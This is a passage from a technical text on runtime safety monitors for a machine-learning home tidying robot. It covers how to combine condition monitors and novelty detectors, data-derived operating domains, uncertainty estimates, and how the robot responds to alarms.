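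ISO 12100 also requires designers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. The tidying robot's declaration excludes children, but designers can foresee that a child will walk into a living room full of toys. Even with C = 0 in the declaration, the manufacturer has to show that the robot detects the child and stops the arm in time, or that the arm is too slow and weak to hurt a child the robot fails to detect.

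## Ways to combine the two monitors

If the tidying robot has both monitors, its manufacturer has to decide what happens when only one raises an alarm. The dim room sets off only the condition monitor, and the printed rug may set off only the novelty detector. Engineers can run the checks one after another, merge the alarms with a rule, compute the limits from data, or combine both monitors' outputs into one estimate of the chance of error.

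### Checks in series

Dario and colleagues run their three runway monitors in a fixed order, starting with the condition monitor and then the novelty detector. The network processes the image only if both accept it. The feature monitor then looks for signs of error, which Guérin and colleagues recommend as the target for monitoring. The system outputs a runway location if every check passes and a rejection otherwise.

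The checks run in this order partly because the first two don't need the network's output, so the system can skip the network when either fails. The researchers also treat familiar images as a subset of the declared domain, so it makes sense to check the domain first. And because the feature monitor did badly on damaged images, they want the novelty detector to remove those before the feature monitor has to make finer distinctions.

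When the checks run in series, their order doesn't change which images the system rejects, because it rejects any image that fails at least one check. The order affects only the computing time and which check's name appears on the alarm.

The problem the robot reports determines how the owner responds. Suppose the living room is dark and the robot's lens is also greasy. If the series of checks ends at the first alarm, the robot reports only "too dark". The owner switches on a lamp, and the robot stops again because of the grease. To avoid this, the robot should run the remaining checks after the first alarm and report all the results.

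An early check can also make a later one more precise. Once the light sensor reads between 150 and 300 lux, the novelty detector can use a threshold set from successful runs in that band. A single threshold for all light levels may be too lenient in some bands and too strict in others. Calibrating each band separately takes more runs, for example 495 for five bands with 99 runs each.

The main weakness of connecting monitors in series is that each one can only reject inputs. Every added monitor prevents some errors but also rejects some inputs the system would have handled correctly. With all three monitors, the runway system rejected about two images in five.

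### Alarm if either monitor reacts, or only if both do

When checks run in series and any one of them can stop the robot, they follow an "either" rule. The alternative is to stop only if both monitors raise an alarm. Both rules combine two yes-or-no alarms into one.

Suppose the condition monitor raises an alarm in 60% of the runs that would fail and in 5% of those that would succeed. For the novelty detector, the figures are 50% and 8%. Suppose also that the alarms are independent among failing runs and among successful ones, so that an alarm from one monitor doesn't make an alarm from the other more or less likely. The "either" rule misses a failure only if both monitors miss it:

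hit rate = 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.80

false-alarm rate = 1 − (0.95 × 0.92) = 0.126

The "both" rule needs two alarms at once:

hit rate = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

false-alarm rate = 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004

If 20 of 1,000 runs would fail, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition monitor alone | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| Novelty detector alone | 10 | 78 | 11% |
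| Either | 16 | 123 | 11% |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 60% |

The "either" rule catches 10 more failures than the "both" rule but raises about 120 more false alarms, or about 12 for each extra failure caught. Those false alarms are worth accepting if a failure means the arm hits someone, but not if it means the arm drops a sock.

Requiring both monitors to raise an alarm before the robot responds doesn't suit this pair. The manufacturer added the novelty detector for conditions that nobody had listed, and the condition monitor usually doesn't raise an alarm in those cases, so the rule would discard the alarms that the detector was added to provide. FIPER can use a "both" rule because its two scores tend to rise together when the policy is likely to fail. Here it makes more sense to respond when either monitor raises an alarm, perhaps with a milder response to the less certain one.

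Before adding a second monitor, a team should also try lowering the novelty detector's threshold until its false-alarm rate matches the pair's 12.6%. If the detector alone then catches 80% of failures, as the pair does, the condition monitor doesn't improve the hit rate, although it still identifies which declared condition was violated.

### Monitors that share a camera

The assumption that the two monitors miss failures independently is usually wrong. In the tidying robot, the people detector and the novelty detector both use the main camera. Suppose the camera's image freezes in one out of every five runs that fail. In those runs, the people detector keeps reporting that the room is empty because it was empty a minute ago, the novelty detector keeps scoring the same familiar image, and both miss the failure.

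To reach overall hit rates of 60% and 50%, the monitors would have to catch 75% and 62.5% of the other failing runs. Even if they are independent in those runs, the "either" rule now catches only

0.8 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.375) = 0.725

of all failures, down from 0.80. In the worst case, the novelty detector catches only failures that the condition monitor also catches, and the combined hit rate is 0.60.

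False alarms can coincide too. Low sun through a window may confuse the people detector and make the image unusual. If every false alarm from the condition monitor coincided with one from the novelty detector, the "both" rule would have a false-alarm rate of 5% rather than the calculated 0.4%.

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a paper on verifiable robots, notes that components with a shared source of error may agree because they make the same mistake, so engineers shouldn't simply multiply their confidences. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, list a related design principle from a French industrial research program: a monitor should share no dangerous failure mode with the function it monitors. The tidying robot violates this principle because a frozen image misleads the policy as well as both monitors. A counter that checks whether new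 images keep arriving would catch the fault, and a thermal camera would give the robot a second way to find people.

Engineers can measure the overlap by running both monitors in the same trials. Suppose one monitor raises an alarm in 60 of 100 failing runs and the other in 50. If the alarms were independent, both monitors would be expected to raise one in 30 of those runs. If both actually do so in 42, the "either" rule catches 60 + 50 − 42 = 68 of the failing runs.

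### A domain computed from recordings

Joint rules leave each monitor unchanged. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas more closely in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. They use the kind of input a condition monitor uses, such as altitude or speed, but compute the limits from recordings, as a novelty detector would.

Each recorded state xᵢ is an anchor point. A new state x has an affinity to it of

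αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The affinity is 1 at the anchor and falls toward 0 with distance. Σᵢ contains a squared width for each measured quantity, which determines how fast the affinity falls. Apart from the factor ½, the exponent is a squared Mahalanobis distance, measured from a single recording instead of from the average. The overall affinity is

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

where ∏ means that the terms for all anchors are multiplied together. This is the arithmetic of the "either" rule, applied to thousands of recordings. A state one width from a single anchor has an affinity of 0.61, and a state one width from each of five anchors has an affinity of 0.99.

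The method sets the widths from the gaps between recordings. Where recordings lie close together, the widths are large enough to bridge the gaps. An isolated recording gets a small width, so it extends the domain only slightly. The state is inside the domain if α(x) is at least ζ, a threshold from conformal calibration on held-out recordings.

Engineers can also supply states they know are outside the domain. If the affinity at any of these states is above a set limit, the method shrinks the anchor with the most influence there, and repeats this until the affinity at all of them is below the limit.

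Christensen and colleagues tested the method on simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 recorded states for vertical maneuvers and 385,925 for horizontal ones. With a false-alarm budget of 10%, the thresholds were 0.992 and 0.986. More than 99% of the test states the method accepted were inside the true domain. But it accepted only 59% of the states inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the recordings didn't cover large parts of either.

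The team also cut a region out of the vertical domain and tested points from it. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the recordings, wrongly accepted 54.7% of these points. The new method wrongly accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% once the team supplied points from the region as known exclusions.

For the tidying robot, the measured quantities could be light, driving speed, payload and the number of adults. If the robot never drove fast in dim light during the recordings, the computed domain would exclude that combination. Nobody would have to write a rule linking speed to light, so the method helps with limits that depend on one another. The method wouldn't help with the printed rug, because none of the four quantities describes it.

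Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows where data are dense, which is not necessarily where the system is safe. A dangerous condition that appears in the recordings stays inside the domain. A robot maker could use only successful runs as anchors, but runs that succeeded by luck would also count.

The widths are another weak point. In a synthetic test with five quantities, sparse data and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the overlap between the computed region and the true one was at most 2.9% of their combined volume with the default widths, but up to 59% with narrower ones. The tidying robot also has about five conditions, so its maker would need to check the widths carefully.

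Because affinity falls smoothly, the researchers suggest using it for graded warnings, so that a system reacts before it reaches the boundary. But this warning zone would have been thin in their vertical test, where lowering the threshold from 0.992 to almost zero raised the share of accepted states inside the domain only from 59% to 63%.

### Limits learned from simulated failures

The density of recordings is a poor measure of safety, so other researchers learn the domain's limits from failures. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) defines the domain as the conditions under which using a learned component doesn't endanger the system. Its monitors use a sequence of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave that domain. The approach doesn't need access to the component's internals, so it would suit a robot maker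 that bought its policy from another company.

The method improves the monitor with counterexamples, which are cases that the monitor gets wrong. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis, applies a variation of it to a simulated car that must not hit a parked one:

1. Simulate many drives and cut them into short windows of distance, steering angle and closing speed.
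2. Label each window by whether the car has crashed one second later.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the label.
4. Simulate new drives in which the car brakes whenever the tree predicts a crash.
5. Add the windows with wrong predictions to the data, fit a new tree and repeat.

Cluitmans ran 50 rounds with 2,000 new drives in each. In the simplest scenario the car never crashed. In more complex ones, the trees became too sensitive, and their alarm rates were much higher than the crash rates. The thesis doesn't report false alarms separately, because once the car has braked, nobody can tell whether it would have crashed.

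A monitor of this kind can put a familiar but dangerous state outside the domain, which density alone can't do. But it depends entirely on the simulator. If none of the simulated living rooms has a rug with printed toys, the loop never produces that counterexample. The tree also can't use a quantity that isn't among its inputs.

### Where the threshold comes from

These methods make it harder to distinguish a condition monitor from a novelty detector. For example, Kaakai and Raffi monitored a network that inspects welds on car axles for Renault. They varied the brightness and blur of test images and set each limit where the network's performance dropped sharply.

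A French testing laboratory, LNE, then tested the monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor caught 99% of the images with medium or strong darkening and nearly all of those with similar brightening. Between 21% and 25% of its brightness alarms were for images with little or no change. For motion blur, it caught 90% to 96%, and 32% of its blur alarms were false. LNE counted damaged images, not the weld network's errors, so these figures don't measure how many bad inspections the monitor would prevent.

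Like the weld monitor, the novelty detector that Dario and colleagues used on runways measures brightness. Its threshold is a quantile of the training data, so it flags values more extreme than nearly all of those in the training images. The weld monitor's limit comes from tests of performance instead.

The two limits can differ for the same robot. Suppose 98% of the tidying robot's training images have a brightness between 70 and 180, on a scale of 0 to 255, but in trials the robot works well from 50 to 170. The quantile limit raises a false alarm for an image at 60, which is unusual but harmless. Only the tested limit flags an image at 175, which is within the usual training range but where the robot tends to fail. Engineers should compare the limits during development. Where the robot works beyond the quantile limit, they can relax that threshold. Where it fails within the limit, they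 need to train the robot better or narrow its domain.

### A single estimate with a scope check

All of these designs give a yes-or-no answer. The German research institute Fraunhofer IESE works on uncertainty wrappers, which instead estimate how likely a model's output is to be wrong. A wrapper is separate software around the model, so engineers don't have to change the model. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) lists the three sources of uncertainty a wrapper covers: the model may be imperfect even on good inputs, the input may be poor, or someone may be using the model outside its intended scope.

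*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) gives rain and darkness as examples of the factors the wrapper uses for input quality. A decision tree divides the intended scope into areas within which the error rate is similar. For the tidying robot, one area might be "light below 300 lux and at least two adults". Experts can read the tree and check whether its divisions make sense.

The engineers then need an error rate for each area. If the robot failed in 6 of 300 test runs in one area, the observed rate is 2%, but the true rate could be higher. The wrapper therefore uses an upper bound at a chosen confidence level, which is about 4% at 95% confidence.

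A separate model estimates the probability that the robot is outside its intended scope. In the traffic-sign example in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), this model compares the car's GPS position with the area for which its makers intended it. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives a formula for adding such a probability to a failure bound:

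probability of failure ≤ u(1 − p) + p

Here u is the upper bound on the model's failure probability inside the scope, and p is the probability of being outside it. Nobody has tested the model outside the scope, so the formula assumes it always fails there. With u = 4% and p = 3%, the bound is 6.9%. In a bright, empty room with u = 1%, the bound is still 4.0%, because p alone contributes 3 percentage points.

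The same paper lets p grow over time because traffic signs may change after the developers collect their data. Toys and furniture change too, so a robot maker would have to revise p regularly even if the robot never leaves the house.

The weakness is again the list of factors, because a printed rug changes neither u nor p if no factor describes it. The team could add the novelty score as a factor and use the tree to check against test runs whether high scores go with more failures. The score would then indicate the risk of failure, which it does not do on its own, but this requires enough failed runs with unfamiliar inputs. The tree's estimate may also jump between 299 and 301 lux.

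The scope check could instead compare whole distributions. *Keep your Distance* (2022) develops SafeML, which measures the statistical distance between training data and data collected during use. The paper likens SafeML to the wrapper's scope check and calculates how many samples the comparison needs. Such a check could detect the home where 40% of the runs involve glasses, but it couldn't assess a single image of a rug.

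An estimate also lets the robot accept different risks in different situations. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022), also from Fraunhofer IESE, evaluates four ways of acting on uncertainty. As *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains, all four replace a value that is too uncertain with a safe one, for example by assuming a slippery road when the friction estimate is poor. In the adaptive versions, the permitted uncertainty depends on the situation, which improved performance in the Fraunhofer evaluation. The tidying robot might accept a 7% chance of failure when moving a soft toy in an empty room, but only 1% when carrying a glass past someone's feet.

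### Responses to named and unexplained alarms

Engineers can prepare a specific response to each violation of a declared condition, but after a novelty alarm they don't know which parts of the robot still work properly.

| Alarm | What should still work | Response | When the robot may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light below 165 lux | Wheels, arm and touch sensors | Put the object down by touch, stop, ask for a lamp | After 3 seconds above 185 lux |
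| Wet floor | Camera and arm | Stop the wheels, finish the current grasp | When the floor is dry |
| Child in the room | All parts of the robot | Stop the arm and keep hold of the object | When the child has left |
| High novelty score | Unknown | Slow down gently, start no new grasp, look again, then ask for help | After a normal second look or a person's approval |

The response to a novelty alarm has to be safe for every likely cause. The lens might be greasy, so the robot shouldn't rely on its camera to drive across the room to a charging station. The floor might be slippery, so it shouldn't brake hard. It can slow down, keep its arm still and hold on to the glass. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends scaling the response to the severity of the problem. Minor uncertainty may call only for another look or a lower speed, while the loss of a safety-critical sensor may require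 an immediate fallback.

A second look takes little effort and often resolves the uncertainty. In *Co-GLANCE* (2026), a system for search-and-rescue robots, a flying robot requests a second look from a ground robot when its confidence in a detection is too low. The tidying robot works alone, but it can move its camera and take another image from the side.

The robot must not resume merely because the novelty score has dropped. When the light level recovers, the cause of the alarm is gone, but a novelty score may drop because the camera has turned away from the rug, which is still there. The second look must therefore include whatever caused the high score. Recovery attempts also need a limit, since *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that repeated automatic recovery can add wear, delay and further contact with objects.

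Until the robot identifies why an image triggered a novelty alarm, the condition monitor should also treat any value from the same camera, such as the number of children, as unknown and use the thermal camera instead.

If the robot asks a person for help, it needs to tell them more than "unusual image." *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a handover communicate the current state, the hazard, the task, the available actions and the time left. The tidying robot could send its owner the image with a message such as "I am holding a glass and have stopped. Please take it or check the rug."

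### From a reviewed alarm to a declared condition

An unexplained alarm is most useful if somebody later finds out what caused it. Suppose 1,000 tidying robots raise 600 unexplained alarms in a month, and their owners have agreed to share the images. Reviewers group similar images and find 45 that show rugs with printed pictures. The team buys such a rug and runs 20 trials, and in 14 of them the robot's arm reaches for a picture on the rug.

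The team now knows the cause and can look for something to measure. A printed car is flat, so a depth sensor can distinguish it from a toy. The new condition is that the object the robot is about to grasp must rise at least 10 mm above the floor:

D_new = D ∧ (h ≥ 10)

where h is the height in millimeters. If the sensor can be wrong by 3 mm, the alarm threshold is 13 mm. The response can now be specific as well. Instead of stopping and calling the owner, the robot skips that target and continues with the next one. It will also leave playing cards on the floor, a loss that the manufacturer may accept.

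For other groups of alarms, the remedy depends on the cause. If the robot works well under black ceilings, the team can add images of them to the unfamiliar-input detector's data. If the robot fails on an object that customers expect it to handle, the policy needs more training. If the images show a fourth adult, the condition was already on the list, but the people detector missed the extra person.

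Each remedy changes something that earlier tests relied on.

| Change | What the team has to test again |
|---|---|
| New declared condition | The sensor's errors, the response time, the fallback, and whether the new formula contradicts itself |
| Novelty detector fitted to more images | The threshold, and every staged change that the old detector caught |
| Policy retrained | Single-factor limits, overall failure rate, and every monitor that uses the policy's features |
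| Camera replaced | The policy, every classifier on that camera, and the novelty detector |

It is easy to forget to retest the detector after refitting it. Suppose reviewers find many harmless alarms from homes with dark walls and add those images to the fitting data. The standard deviations of floor and wall brightness grow by half, while the averages and the correlation stay the same. All squared Mahalanobis distances then shrink by a factor of 2.25. The score of the image with the lamp reflected in a wet floor falls from 22.5 to 10, so a detector with a threshold of 15 no longer catches it.

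*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends analyzing the impact of every safety-relevant change. A small change may need only targeted tests, but a change to the robot's body or core behavior may require re-evaluating the whole system. A better average benchmark score doesn't justify releasing an update.

By reviewing alarms alone, the team can't find a condition that never causes one, such as the polished floor. The same survey therefore recommends also recording near misses, repeated attempts and human corrections. If wheels slip in 30 homes and the owners of 25 mention the same floor polish, the team can find that cause without a novelty alarm.

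### A full design for the tidying robot

The manufacturer could divide the checks by how quickly the robot has to react.

The fastest checks run ten times a second on a small separate computer that can stop the motors by itself. They monitor lighting, whether children or pets are present, whether new camera images are arriving, and how far wheel rotation differs from the robot's actual movement. The robot stops if either the main camera or the thermal camera detects a child or pet. This rule is right because a miss could injure someone and the two cameras share few causes of error.

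Before each pick-up, the robot checks the floor, the number of adults and the height of the target. It then computes two novelty scores, one from simple image properties to catch a smeared lens and one from the policy's features to catch unfamiliar scenes. Before it opens a lid, it also asks a vision-language model whether the movement could knock something over. The robot is standing still at that point, so it can wait a few seconds for the answer. While the arm moves, the robot compares each new plan with the previous one.

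Any single check can interrupt the robot's work. Violating a declared condition triggers the response specified for that condition, and a high novelty score triggers the cautious response. If several alarms occur at once, the robot follows the most restrictive response. For example, the robot would normally put down a glass when the room goes dark, but if a child is also in the room, it keeps its arm still until the child has left.

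The manufacturer can estimate how often the robot will needlessly ask its owner for help. If the two novelty scores together cause two unnecessary pauses a day and a second look resolves three out of four, the robot asks about once every two days. The other checks add to that number, so the manufacturer has to measure the total in real homes.

With these checks, the scenes from earlier sections might go as follows.

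| Scene | Check that reacts | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Room at 120 lux | Light sensor | Puts down any object and asks for a lamp, although it could have continued |
| Rug with printed toys | Height of the target | Skips the picture and continues |
| Cup in the shape of a cactus | Novelty score from policy features | Looks again, then asks the owner |
| Greasy lens | Novelty score from image properties | Stops, treats camera-based conditions as unknown and asks for a wipe |
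| Polished floor | Wheel slip | Slides briefly, then slows down |
| Vase on the toy box | Vision-language model, if it recognizes the danger | Leaves the lid closed |
| Black ceiling | Novelty score until the team has refitted the detector | Pauses at first, works normally later |
| Plain white mug | Possibly the comparison of plans | May still drop the mug |

Because of the case in the last row, the robot has one more layer of protection that doesn't depend on any monitor. The motor controller limits the arm's speed and force at all times. The robot also carries breakable objects close to the floor, so if every check misses the mug and the robot drops it, the mug falls only a few centimeters onto the carpet.
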